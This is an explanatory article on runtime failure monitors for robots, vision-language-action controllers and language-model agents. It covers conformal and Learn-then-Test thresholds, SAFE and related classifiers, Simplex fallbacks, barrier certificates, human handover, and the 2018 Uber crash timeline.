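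Results for vision-language-action models, large controllers that take camera images and a written instruction, are just as uneven. On a scale where 1 means the score perfectly separates failed from successful runs, Seligmann and colleagues measured 0.98 for STAC on a task with cups and 0.18 on a task with a drawer, with the same controller. Their own method uses only the plan that the controller already generates. It compares this plan with the previous one, adjusts for the robot's speed, and averages the result over time. It scored 0.97 on the cup task and 0.83 on the drawer task, with almost no extra calculation.

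Agia and colleagues describe STAC's computational overhead as negligible for the controllers they tested, but Seligmann and colleagues found that STAC could not keep up with these larger controllers. They add that a delay can itself disturb a moving robot and push it into unfamiliar situations.

None of this evidence supports choosing a monitor based on its published average. An engineer should test several scores on recordings of the robot's own task, including any available failures, and compare the results with a simple time limit.

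### What the guarantee leaves out

A conformal threshold limits false alarms but not misses. The guarantee would hold even if the scores were random numbers, and the monitor would then be no better than the hospital alarm that didn't depend on the patients. Even a carefully designed score can do little better when it isn't suited to the kind of failure that occurs. On the covering task, STAC had a 7% false alarm rate and missed 88% of failures.

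Agia notes that a guarantee against misses requires failed runs for calibration. With 20 failed runs, the engineer could take the highest score from each and set the threshold at the second smallest of these. A new failed run would then have a 2/21 (9.5%) probability of staying below the threshold and being missed. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) controls the share of missed fires in camera images, and cites Luo and colleagues for robot warning systems with a provable miss rate.

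This guarantee covers only failures that resemble the collected ones, and it does not limit false alarms. Collecting enough failures also takes many runs if the robot rarely fails. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 10% requires at least nine failed runs, and a robot that succeeds 96% of the time needs about 225 runs to produce them.

The guarantee on false alarms applies only to successful runs under familiar conditions. Xu and colleagues also tested their real robot in unfamiliar settings, using bands calibrated on familiar runs. Most of the scores led to alarms in most runs, and in some tests nearly every successful run triggered one. With the crumpled towel, the robot still succeeded in 29 of 50 runs, so a monitor that stopped every run would have interrupted all of those successes.

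Xu and colleagues suggest that many of these successes were slow or jerky and should perhaps count as failures. That may be reasonable if jerky movements are dangerous, but for an operator who only wants a folded towel, these alarms would still be false. In simulation, bands calibrated on familiar runs worked well even after the camera moved, so the problem depends on how strongly a change affects the robot's behaviour.

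The false alarm rate also depends on the score a monitor uses. When Agia and colleagues gave a robot boxes of unfamiliar sizes, it closed 41% of them. Three monitors that compared camera images with those from earlier successes raised an alarm in every successful run. STAC, whose threshold came from the same procedure, did so in only 7%. STAC checks whether the robot's plans agree with each other, and its plans for closing a large box can still agree even though the box looks unfamiliar.

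Römer and colleagues show how the choice of rule shifts the balance between false alarms and missed failures. FIPER's two scores can each have a conformal band or a separate threshold for every step, and the monitor can raise an alarm only when both scores are high or when either one is.

| When FIPER raises an alarm | Failures detected | Successful runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores exceed their bands | 72% | 16% |
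| Both scores exceed their per-step thresholds | 91% | 35% |
| Either score exceeds its band | 98% | 82% |

The first rule has a guarantee, but it raised an alarm in 16% of successful runs, although the levels in these tests averaged 5.5%. The tests included successful runs under unfamiliar conditions, which the guarantee does not cover, and the real tasks had only ten calibration runs. The second rule has no guarantee but detects far more failures. It might suit a robot working next to a patient, if staff can tolerate it interrupting a third of successful runs.

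*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) says that a threshold may stop being valid even in a familiar setting, because hardware wears, sensors drift and people change how they operate the robot. It recommends setting the threshold again during long deployments. Xu and colleagues obtained better results on the real robot when they calibrated the band on successful runs from each new setting. A robot that moves to a new kitchen therefore needs at least 19 successful runs there to support a 5% level, plus the runs that determine the average curve, and someone has to watch it until those runs are complete.

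Unfamiliarity is a weaker sign of failure for large controllers, because they can often handle objects and rooms they have never seen. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much a few versions of the same controller differ in the actions they propose. An unfamiliar towel raises no alarm if all versions would fold it the same way. The paper reports an overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than that of existing methods. As with classifiers, the method misses mistakes that all versions share.

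## Robot monitors trained on failed runs

*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested a vision-language-action model in 1,400 simulated runs under unfamiliar conditions, such as a changed camera position, lighting, instruction or object layout. The robot still succeeded in 751 runs, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar conditions, if used to predict failure, would have raised a false alarm in each of those.

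A classifier trained on both successes and failures can learn what distinguishes the 649 failed runs. A controller that has mastered a single task produces few failed runs to train on, but these large controllers produce many. According to *SAFE* (2025), they succeed in up to 80–90% of runs on tasks they were trained on, but in only 30–60% on new ones.

### How SAFE works

Before a vision-language-action model outputs a movement, its last layer holds activations, a long list of numbers that combine information from the camera images and the instruction. SAFE plotted these activations for many simulated runs. Failed runs from different tasks gathered in the same region of the plot, and one run entered that region when the robot dropped a pot. This suggested that a monitor could learn signs of failure on some tasks and recognise them on others.

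SAFE is a small network that reads the activations:

1. Engineers collect successful and failed runs on several tasks and label each run with its outcome.
2. Every step of a run gets the run's label. The network learns to give high scores to steps from failed runs and low scores to steps from successful ones.
3. In operation, one version of SAFE scores each step separately and adds up the scores. Another, an LSTM, keeps a memory of earlier steps and outputs a score between 0 and 1.
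4. SAFE raises an alarm when the score leaves a conformal band, calibrated on other successful runs of the same tasks.

The controller computes the activations anyway, so SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step.

The developers tested SAFE on simulated tasks, some of which they held back from training. They measured how often SAFE gave a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows averages over four combinations of controller and simulator.

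| Monitor | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, adding up step scores | 81% | 78% |
| SAFE, with memory | 82% | 77% |
| Distance to stored activations | 81% | 74% |
| logpZO | 80% | 71% |

SAFE's lead on unseen tasks is about four points. The developers also gave failed runs to the last two methods, so the comparison cannot show how much the failed runs contribute. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this by comparing SAFE with a score that measures only the distance from successful runs, on six simulated test sets with changing conditions. SAFE ranked failures better on a set of long tasks, by 74% to 66%, but the distance score was better on four of the six sets. The two methods used different activations in some of these tests, which may account for part of the difference.

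SAFE's hardware test used a Franka robot arm on 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each. The version of SAFE that adds up scores ranked runs better than any other method, and the version with memory did about as well as the best distance method. Even a monitor meant to work across tasks therefore needed several hundred labelled runs.

VLA-Scope predicts failure from a condensed record of the network's activations, the size and steadiness of the robot's movement commands, and an estimate of what has changed in the scene. After 60 of at most 220 actions, it ranked simulated runs on held-out tasks with 85% accuracy, compared with 79% without the activations. But the complete system calculates a failure score only if it first classifies the opening scene as unusual. It missed 15% of the changed scenes, including 39% of those with a new object layout. Zhu and colleagues tested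 the predictor without this filter, so the 85% does not account for these misses.

### Finding the moment of failure

If a cup slips from the gripper at step 60 of a 100-step run, SAFE labels all 100 steps as failure, although the first 59 may look just like those of a successful run. Two projects from 2026 changed the labels in nearly opposite ways.

| Monitor | Steps 1–59 | Steps 60–100 |
|---|---|---|
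| SAFE | Failure | Failure |
| FailureSpot | Normal | Failure |
| VLA-TuG | Failure | Left out |

*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) learns to recognise that a failure has begun. Labelling its training data requires someone to watch the recordings and mark the moment a failure begins, so the researchers tried to minimise this work. They first trained a small network on labels calculated automatically from the robot's planned movements, counting large movements and disagreement between successive plans as signs of failure. They then had people annotate only the 15% of runs on seen tasks for which the network's predictions were least certain, and trained it further on those.

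The tests used ten simulated tasks, seven of them unseen. The table shows ranking accuracy on the unseen tasks for whole runs and individual steps, using the better version of each monitor.

| Controller | SAFE, runs | FailureSpot, runs | SAFE, steps | FailureSpot, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 68% | 82% | 77% | 91% |
| π0-FAST | 73% | 83% | 82% | 86% |
| OpenVLA | 57% | 56% | 68% | 67% |

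FailureSpot did clearly better with the first two controllers but had no advantage with OpenVLA. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because OpenVLA plans only one action at a time, so successive plans never overlap and cannot conflict.

The human annotations were essential. With π0, a network trained only on the automatic labels ranked individual steps with 31% accuracy, worse than guessing, probably because π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, which produces consistent plans. Annotating randomly chosen runs raised accuracy to 78%, and annotating the most uncertain ones raised it to 91%. All of this evidence comes from simulation.

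*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* avoids annotation. Its network learns to make the highest score in a failed run, wherever it occurs, exceed the highest score in a successful one. Within a failed run, it also learns to keep scores higher after the sharpest jump than before it. In tests that included a real xArm 6 robot, the method improved balanced accuracy by up to 11.7 percentage points over the strongest earlier classifier.

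VLA-TuG is meant to raise its alarm before a failure happens. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* that steps after a failure teach a network to recognize the aftermath, such as a cup on the floor, instead of what comes before the failure. They therefore left those steps out of the training. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, marked the moment of failure in each video for about one cent per failed run.

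Podolinsky and colleagues counted a failure as detected only if the monitor raised an alarm at or before the failure. Their score is the share of failures detected, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect monitor scores 100, and one that raises alarms at random at the start of runs scores 20. The researchers trained the same network with different labels and tested each version on simulated tasks that were new, that combined familiar elements in a new way, or that required an entirely new skill.

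| Steps labelled as failure | New task | New combination | New skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the failure, later steps left out | 40 | 47 | 39 |
| The whole failed run, as in SAFE | 38 | 31 | 22 |
| From about 2.4 seconds before the failure to the end | 31 | 25 | 17 |

Leaving out the later steps mattered little on new tasks but a lot on new skills, where the network with SAFE's labels barely beat chance. The better version of SAFE itself, with its own network and settings, scored 42, 46 and 30. VLA-TuG's advantage over SAFE on this benchmark is therefore mostly on new skills. On a smaller benchmark of ten tasks, the choice of labels mattered less, and VLA-TuG beat SAFE with one controller but lost to it with another.

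In 399 runs on a physical Kinova arm, 254 of which failed, VLA-TuG scored 26 on unseen tasks and SAFE scored 25, both close to a random alarm's score of 20. When Podolinsky and colleagues shifted the labeled time of failure one second later, SAFE scored higher than VLA-TuG. These methods therefore still give little useful early warning of failures on unfamiliar real tasks.

Podolinsky and colleagues also tested FailureSpot, but had to write their own version because no code was public. It scored lower than SAFE on the larger benchmark, though their measure doesn't count alarms just after a failure as successes, and FailureSpot's labels train it to raise alarms then. An operator who wants to stop a robot soon after it drops something may still prefer FailureSpot's labels, but preventing the drop requires labels like VLA-TuG's.

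### Thresholds on new tasks

Even a good score needs a threshold, and a threshold calibrated on familiar tasks may not suit new ones. Podolinsky and colleagues report that VLA-TuG's error bounds remained valid on unseen tasks "in up to 86% of runs", compared with at most 21% for other methods. Here "runs" means the 14 repetitions of the whole experiment, not a robot's attempts at a task. Each repetition had its own training, threshold and test on unseen tasks, and a bound counted as valid if the error rate in that test stayed within the chosen limit.

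VLA-TuG sets its threshold with Learn-then-Test, a procedure that needs both successful and failed runs for calibration. The engineer chooses a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures to detect in time. For each possible threshold, the procedure calculates how likely the calibration results would be if the threshold missed either target. It accepts the threshold only if that probability is very small, and it returns none if no threshold passes. With 90% confidence, every accepted threshold meets both targets on new runs of the familiar tasks.

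This makes the threshold strict. Suppose there are 80 successful calibration runs and the limit on false alarms is 15%. With a conformal threshold, 11 of those runs would trigger an alarm. Learn-then-Test accepts a threshold only if at most 3 do. If the true false-alarm rate were 15%, the probability of 3 or fewer alarms would be 0.13%. Learn-then-Test requires this probability to be below 0.25% because it tests many thresholds.

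The next table shows how often each limit held on unseen tasks. The conformal method in the last column used a constant threshold.

| False-alarm limit | Detection target | Repetitions with a threshold | False-alarm limit held | Detection target held | Limit held, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 14 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 14 |
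| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 14 |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 14 |

The 86% is 6 of the 7 repetitions in which Learn-then-Test gave a threshold, and it refers only to false alarms. In the other seven repetitions, Learn-then-Test gave no threshold. The 21% is 3 of all 14 repetitions, because the conformal method always gives a threshold. This figure applies only to this conformal method and to limits of 15% or more. A second method, the changing band that SAFE uses, kept to the 15% limit in 4 of 14 repetitions (29%).

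The targets in the first row are also weak, because an alarm that went off at random at the start of 15% of runs would meet both. In practice, VLA-TuG did better than such an alarm, detecting 27% of failures in time on unseen tasks with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

Much of the advantage seems to come from the stricter threshold. With a 20% limit, Learn-then-Test had a 15.5% false alarm rate on unseen tasks and detected 37% of failures in time. With a 10% limit, the conformal method had a 15.6% false alarm rate and detected 35%. The comparison is rough because the averages cover different repetitions, but an engineer who expects new tasks could get a similar result by choosing a lower conformal limit. Learn-then-Test also has the benefit of showing when the calibration data cannot support the desired targets.

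Like the conformal guarantee, the Learn-then-Test guarantee does not formally cover unseen tasks. The evidence for Learn-then-Test is also limited to simulation. On the Kinova arm, each repetition had only 12 to 14 successful calibration runs, too few for the method to give useful bounds.

### Monitors that keep learning after release

Wear, changed lighting or a controller update can make the score unreliable, as well as the threshold. If failed runs then score lower than successful ones, no threshold can separate them. But the robot's operator usually learns how each run ended, and Jadhav and colleagues use this information to update both the score and the threshold.

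Their monitor, SFF, starts as a small network trained before release. Its last layer calculates the score as a weighted sum of 130 numbers. After each run, SFF keeps the rest of the network fixed and chooses new weights that minimise

average squared difference between score and outcome, summed over past runs + a × (distance from the original weights)²

The outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Older runs count slightly less, and *a* sets how strongly the original weights constrain the new ones. The score therefore barely changes after a few runs, but adapts as outcomes accumulate.

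The threshold follows a separate rule. For a target false-alarm rate of 10%, it rises by 0.045 after a successful run with an alarm and falls by 0.005 after a successful run without one, so the changes cancel out when one successful run in ten has an alarm. Failed runs do not change the threshold.

If the rule also applied to failed runs, every correct alarm would raise the threshold as if it were a false alarm. The threshold would then settle where 10% of all runs trigger an alarm. If 40 of 100 runs fail, at most 10 of them could trigger one, so the monitor would miss at least 30. When Jadhav and colleagues tried this in simulation, the share of failed runs with an alarm fell from 94% to 29%. The false-alarm rate also fell, from 8.2% to 0.5%, so an operator who looked only at false alarms would have thought the monitor had improved.

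The main simulated tests changed the lighting, objects, camera or robot mechanics every 60 runs without signalling the change to the monitor. SFF ranked failures better than the same monitor without updates on four of five test sets, by 2 to 5 percentage points. SFF's false-alarm rate was between 8.2% and 8.9% on every set, compared with 8.2% to 23.2% for SAFE's fixed band.

When the light and the objects changed together, SFF's false-alarm rate rose to between 19% and 37%, compared with 14% to 28% for the monitor without updates. Many more runs fail under these conditions, so there are few successes from which to update the threshold. In one test set 78% of these runs failed, so a block of 60 contained only about 13 successes. The rule's guarantee allows periods with more false alarms because it limits only the average rate over all successful runs. After 1,000 successes, that average is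 within about two percentage points of the target.

The evidence from real robots covers only how well the monitors rank runs. Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of four controllers on SO-101 robot arms, switching to another task or controller version partway through. After the switch, the monitor without updates ranked failures with 54% accuracy and SFF with 66%. SFF had no advantage in the first ten runs but led by 71% to 51% in runs 21 to 30. Five calibration runs were too few to set a 10% threshold, so the researchers report no false-alarm rate for the real robots.

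Updating can also lower accuracy when the task has not changed. Before the switch, SFF's accuracy was 56%, compared with 62% for the monitor without updates and 68% for SAFE. An operator who knows when the task changes can instead retrain the monitor at that point. This simpler policy gave 61% accuracy after the switch, about four points below SFF.

Both updates rely on correct outcomes. If an alarm stops the robot, nobody learns whether the run would have failed. Outcomes can also be wrong. When Jadhav and colleagues reversed a fifth of the outcomes used to update the score, ranking accuracy fell by about 1 to 4 points, but they still used the correct outcomes to update the threshold. In service, an operator might record a silent failure as a success. If the monitor had correctly raised an alarm during that run, the rule would treat the alarm as false and raise the threshold, making the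 monitor less likely to detect the next failure of the same kind.

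## What to do when a monitor raises an alarm

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs and fails in 20 of them. Its monitor detects 80% of failures and raises false alarms in 10% of successful runs. It therefore raises 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only 14% of its alarms are correct. The operator still has to decide, often within seconds, whether to stop the robot.

### When acting beats continuing

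Let q be the probability that a run with an alarm would fail if the robot carried on, here 14%. An intervention rescues a failing run with probability r and then saves an amount L. Interrupting a good run costs c. Acting is better on average when

q · r · L > (1 − q) · c

Suppose a broken cup takes ten minutes to clean up and an unnecessary stop wastes one minute. If stopping the robot prevents half of the breakages, the 16 correct alarms save 80 minutes and the 98 false ones waste 98, so the operator would do better to ignore the monitor. If the alarms came early enough to prevent nine breakages in ten, they would save 144 minutes. A milder response can also make the monitor worth using. If the robot only slowed down for ten seconds at each alarm, the false alarms would waste about 16 minutes in total.

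An intervention can also turn a good run into a failure. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, studied this in software agents built on language models. Let p be the failure rate without a monitor, r the share of failing tasks that the monitored system completes, and d the share of otherwise successful tasks that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

p · r − (1 − p) · d

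which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). Here r and d already include the monitor's misses and false alarms.

The monitor was a small language model that gave failing attempts higher scores than successful ones about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's instructions. The table shows success rates for three agents on multi-step questions and simulated household tasks, with the best of four monitor settings.

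| Agent's language model | Questions, alone | Questions, monitored | Household, alone | Household, monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 55% | 6% | 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70% | 70% | 15% | 16% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64% | 39% | 16% | 17% |

The monitor helped only slightly, and only where most tasks were already failing without it. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect failure prediction would add at most 4 to 8 percentage points, because agents often cope badly with being corrected halfway through a task.

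One study recommends a trial on 50 tasks, with and without interventions, before switching a monitor on. In its trial on household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time without interventions. Interventions rescued about 12% of the tasks that would have failed and spoiled about 56% of those that would have succeeded. At those rates, interventions help only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time, so the trial predicted a small gain, correctly. But an agent that fails 89% of the time completes only five or six of 50 tasks, which is a very small sample for estimating how often interventions spoil a success. A trial this small can reveal a collapse like MiniMax's but can't reliably measure a gain of two or three percentage points.

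### Comparing two futures from the same moment

In a simulator, researchers can try both stopping a robot and letting it continue from the same moment, which they can't do with a real one. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, in 1,562 simulated runs, 262 of which failed. They saved the complete state of the simulator and controller every eight or ten steps, then restarted from these points about 128,000 times with small random disturbances.

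From each point, the robot either continued or ran a fixed recovery script, in which the arm froze, put down whatever it was holding and drew back before the controller resumed. The researchers called a point recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%. The table shows how many failed runs contained at least one such point.

| Controller and conditions | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by the script |
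|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, changed scenes | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, changed scenes | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, disturbed movements | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, more strongly disturbed movements | 87 | 51 | 41 |

The same script more than doubled the number of recoverable runs in the first row but reduced it in the last two, possibly because the script uses 20 to 30 of the remaining steps. An engineer therefore has to test a recovery procedure under the conditions in which the robot will use it.

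Alarms also tended to come too late. In the first row, the median last step from which the robot could recover, even with the script, was step 64 of 220. A simple monitor that raised an alarm when the robot's hand stopped making progress did so at a median of step 133.

### What a false alarm costs

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated whether it pays to stop the robot at an alarm, reset the scene and start again. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and the cost of time so that a typical successful run costs 0.1. For the progress monitor on OpenVLA-OFT in changed scenes, the calculation goes as follows:

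1. A failing run lasts 220 steps. Stopping it at step 133 saves 87 steps, which are worth 0.09.
2. A false alarm costs a reset (1) and a new attempt (0.30, including possible further failures), but saves the rest of the interrupted run (0.06). The net cost is 1.24, about 14 times what a correct alarm saves.
3. The controller fails in 13.7% of runs, or 0.159 failures per success, and the monitor detects 87.9% of them. The highest false-alarm rate that pays is therefore 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.09 / 1.24, or about 1%.

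The researchers set the monitor's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the actual rate was 7.25%. In 1,000 attempts, its correct alarms would save about as much time as 11 resets take, and its false alarms would waste about as much as 78 resets take. Even a monitor that recognised every failure at the first step would waste more time than it saved if its false-alarm rate exceeded about 3% with this controller or 2% with π0.5.

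In the changed scenes, none of the monitors tested was shown to cost less than never intervening. The monitor modelled on SAFE ranked failures well, but it raised false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs at a threshold meant to give 5%. When the researchers instead chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response never raised an alarm. Using the recovery script instead of a reset cut the extra cost to between a third and a thirteenth of its previous level, but still gave no clear benefit. The SAFE-style monitor saved money in three of six tests with the disturbed controllers, which failed more often.

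These results all come from simulation, and all 262 failures were timeouts. The robot never broke anything, so an alarm could only save time. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and every correct alarm came early enough to prevent it, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate for the progress monitor would be about 11% by the same calculation, and the monitor would be worth using. The conclusion could therefore be quite different for a robot that handles glass or works near people.

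A simple time limit, which stopped every run at step 168, cost almost the same as never intervening and less than the progress monitor.

### Switching to a simpler controller

A robot arm on a table can usually just stop, but a car at speed or a drone in the air needs a controller that brings it to safety. The Simplex architecture is an established design for this. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes how it applies to systems with neural networks. The network normally controls the machine, a simple, trusted controller serves as the fallback, and a decision module chooses between them.

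*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback doesn't have to do the network's job. A delivery robot's fallback may only be able to stop the robot. But the fallback should work differently from the network, because a second copy of the network could make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives this as a reason for pairing different methods or sensors.

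The decision module needs a specification of the states from which the fallback can still recover. Suppose a car's fallback is to brake at 7 metres per second squared. The car stops after v²/(2 × 7) metres, where v is its initial speed in metres per second. At 50 km/h, this is about 14 metres. The recoverable states are all combinations of speed and distance in which the obstacle is farther away than the stopping distance. If the car is 12 metres from the obstacle at 50 km/h, switching to the fallback no longer prevents the crash.

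The module therefore has to switch while the car is still in a recoverable state. If the module checks ten times a second, the car covers another 1.4 metres between checks, so the module has to switch at about 15 metres, or earlier if the network might accelerate in the meantime. This check can catch a silent failure of the controller because it doesn't depend on the network's confidence or on whether the camera image looks familiar. But it needs correct measurements of speed and distance, so if the same faulty camera supplies the distance, the module may miss the obstacle too.

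For most machines, engineers can only estimate the recoverable set. Overestimating it is dangerous because the module may switch too late, while underestimating it makes the module switch too early. If the engineers assume a wet road on which the car brakes half as hard, the module takes over at about 29 metres, even on dry days when the network would have braked in time.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this caution by calculating recoverable sets in advance for different conditions and several fallback controllers. The decision module then combines the sets that currently apply. This took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between two commands. The researchers report that the method kept a wheeled robot safe when they injected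 faults, and that it also worked on a physical robot steered by a network trained to imitate demonstrations.

Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between the network and a fallback controller can itself make a machine unstable. One remedy is to use two limits, so that the fallback takes over at 15 metres, for example, and the network regains control only beyond 25. They also run the fallback and the decision module on the same chip as the network but separately from its software, so the fallback can take over even if the network's answer arrives late or the network's operating system fails.

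### Monitoring a learned safety certificate

A barrier certificate is a function that gives each state of a system a number B describing how close it is to danger. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, require three properties:

1. B is never negative.
2. B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
3. From any safe state, the average value of B after the next step is no higher than its present value.

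If all three conditions hold, the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most B's starting value. Suppose B starts at 0.05. Its average over many runs cannot rise above 0.05, and B reaches at least 1 in every run that becomes unsafe, so at most 5% of runs can become unsafe.

For complicated machines, engineers may train a second network to calculate B. The third property may then fail in places the training data did not cover. It may also fail when a motor wears out. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, had already proposed checking a certificate during operation, because a monitor that checks only for unsafe states warns too late. One of their monitors estimates how much time remains before a violation.

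Cao and colleagues use a betting test like the hospital's, but bet that B will rise:

M_new = M_old × (1 + λ(B_new − B_old))

If B rises from 0.05 to 0.09 with a stake λ of 10, the evidence M grows by a factor of 1.4. The stake depends on recent changes in B and is zero when B has mostly been falling. A long healthy period therefore uses up little evidence, which avoids a weakness of the hospital's test with a constant stake. At a false-alarm level of 10%, the monitor normally raises an alarm when M reaches 10.

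The researchers tested this on π0.5 in simulation. They rotated its movement commands or pushed the robot's hand, and counted a run as unsafe if the hand left a set area. When the monitor raised an alarm, the robot stopped and locked its joints. The table shows 180 runs with faults. The false-alarm limit is the highest probability of an alarm in a run for which the certificate is valid.

| Alarm threshold | False-alarm limit | Left the safe area | Completed the task |
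|---|---|---|---|
| No stop | – | 83 | 12 |
| Starts near 4 and rises to 10 | 27% | 19 | 10 |
| Always 10 | 10% | 40 | 10 |
| Starts near 550 and falls to 10 | 10% | 65 | 12 |

The best protection came with the weakest guarantee. No threshold caused a false alarm in 30 runs without faults, but by the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%. In some runs the hand left the area within two seconds, before enough evidence had built up. The certificate also used the exact positions of all objects from the simulator, which a real robot would have to estimate from its sensors.

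An alarm here means that the certificate is no longer reliable; it does not predict an accident. When the researchers pushed the hand with a weak force, the monitor raised an alarm in 15 of 30 runs, although the hand never left the safe area even when it was not stopped. Stopping the hand after alarms reduced the number of completed tasks from 12 to 10.

### Handing over to a person

*Runtime Monitoring for Unmanned Aerospace Systems with Neural Network Components* (He and Schumann, 2022) describes fallbacks for a taxiing aircraft that range from estimating its position using its previous movements to stopping and contacting a remote operator. The aircraft should stop before contacting the operator, because a person needs time to understand the situation.

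Suppose a driver takes five seconds to look up, recognise an obstacle and start braking. At 50 km/h the car travels 69 metres in that time and needs another 14 to stop, so the alarm has to come at least 83 metres before the obstacle. The automatic fallback needed only 15 metres. If the warning time is shorter than the person's reaction time, the machine has to enter a safe state before requesting human help.

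Brief disturbances shouldn't lead to a call for help. He and Schumann suggest, for example, tolerating an implausible heading from the network if it lasts less than two seconds. The aircraft taxis at up to 5 metres per second, so it could travel up to ten metres before anyone reacts.

People also judge wrongly, as a remote assistant did when a Waymo robotaxi requested help. In the example with 114 alarms, an operator who confirms 90% of the correct alarms and 10% of the false ones would stop about 14 failing runs and 10 good ones, which is much better than stopping at every alarm. But if dozens of false alarms lead the operator to dismiss half of the correct ones too, the monitor and operator together stop only 8 of the 20 failures, or 40%, although the monitor alone detects 80%. A test of the monitor should therefore include the people who respond to it, and the alarms should be as rare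 and as often false as in service.

### When the network improves and its monitor gets worse

Developers often retrain a network while leaving its monitor unchanged. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) used a simulated car to study whether this is safe. They saved five versions of the car's driving network during training and tested each in 2,400 scenarios. The monitor, a conventional program, measured distances with a laser scanner and braked if a collision was imminent. They then replayed each crash with the monitor able to brake in the last two seconds.

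The table compares the second and fifth versions in heavy traffic.

| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Further training made the network 26% safer on its own, but the car with both the network and its monitor crashed 18% more often than before. The network had learned to avoid many of the situations in which the monitor could help, and the monitor could not prevent a larger share of the remaining crashes. A developer who assumed that the monitor still worked as well as it had with version 2 would have expected 0.107 crashes per kilometre across all traffic conditions, but the actual rate was 0.174.

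The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. The cars crashed far more often than any real product would, all five versions came from a single training process, and the simulation left out crashes that unnecessary braking might cause. Terrosi and colleagues say the numbers do not apply to real vehicles. They conclude that developers need to test the network and monitor together after every change to the network.

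Testing the monitor on a new version of the network requires new failures, because the new version may no longer make the mistakes that caused the old one's crashes. Measuring the share of failures the monitor prevents to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 failures. If 2% of runs fail, that means 5,000 runs, and a network that fails less often needs more. Developers also have to recheck the alarm threshold of any monitor that, like SAFE, reads the network's activations.

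Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether training a network on its monitor's alarms would make the problem worse. It might, because such training mainly removes failures that the monitor can detect. Cao and colleagues used recorded runs, many of them cut short by an alarm, to correct the robot's commands. This raised completed tasks from 12 to 101 of 180 and left only one run outside the safe area, so the method can be worthwhile. But a low number of alarms after such a correction is weak evidence of safety until someone has also checked the runs without alarms.

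## How failures of road vehicles were found

When a self-driving car hits someone or breaks a traffic law, outsiders often see it, and American regulators can demand the recordings. Four cases show what the vehicles' own monitoring reported and what it left out. Investigators have closed the two older cases, which involved Uber and Cruise. The inquiries into Tesla and Waymo are still open, so regulators have published mostly evidence and concerns about them.

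### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel. In the car's video, Herzberg appears out of the dark just before the impact. After watching it, the local police chief said the crash would have been hard to avoid, whether a person or the car was driving.

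The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot issue penalties, published the timeline from the car's log in its 2019 report on the collision.

| Seconds before impact | What the car recorded |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The laser scanner detects her, and the class changes to "other" |
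| 4.2 to 2.7 | The class switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The class changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is imminent, but holds back its response for one second |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and begins to slow down |

When the software first detected Herzberg, the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. At the braking rate from the earlier Simplex example, it could have stopped in about 28 metres. But each time the software reclassified her, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it failed to recognise that she was steadily crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

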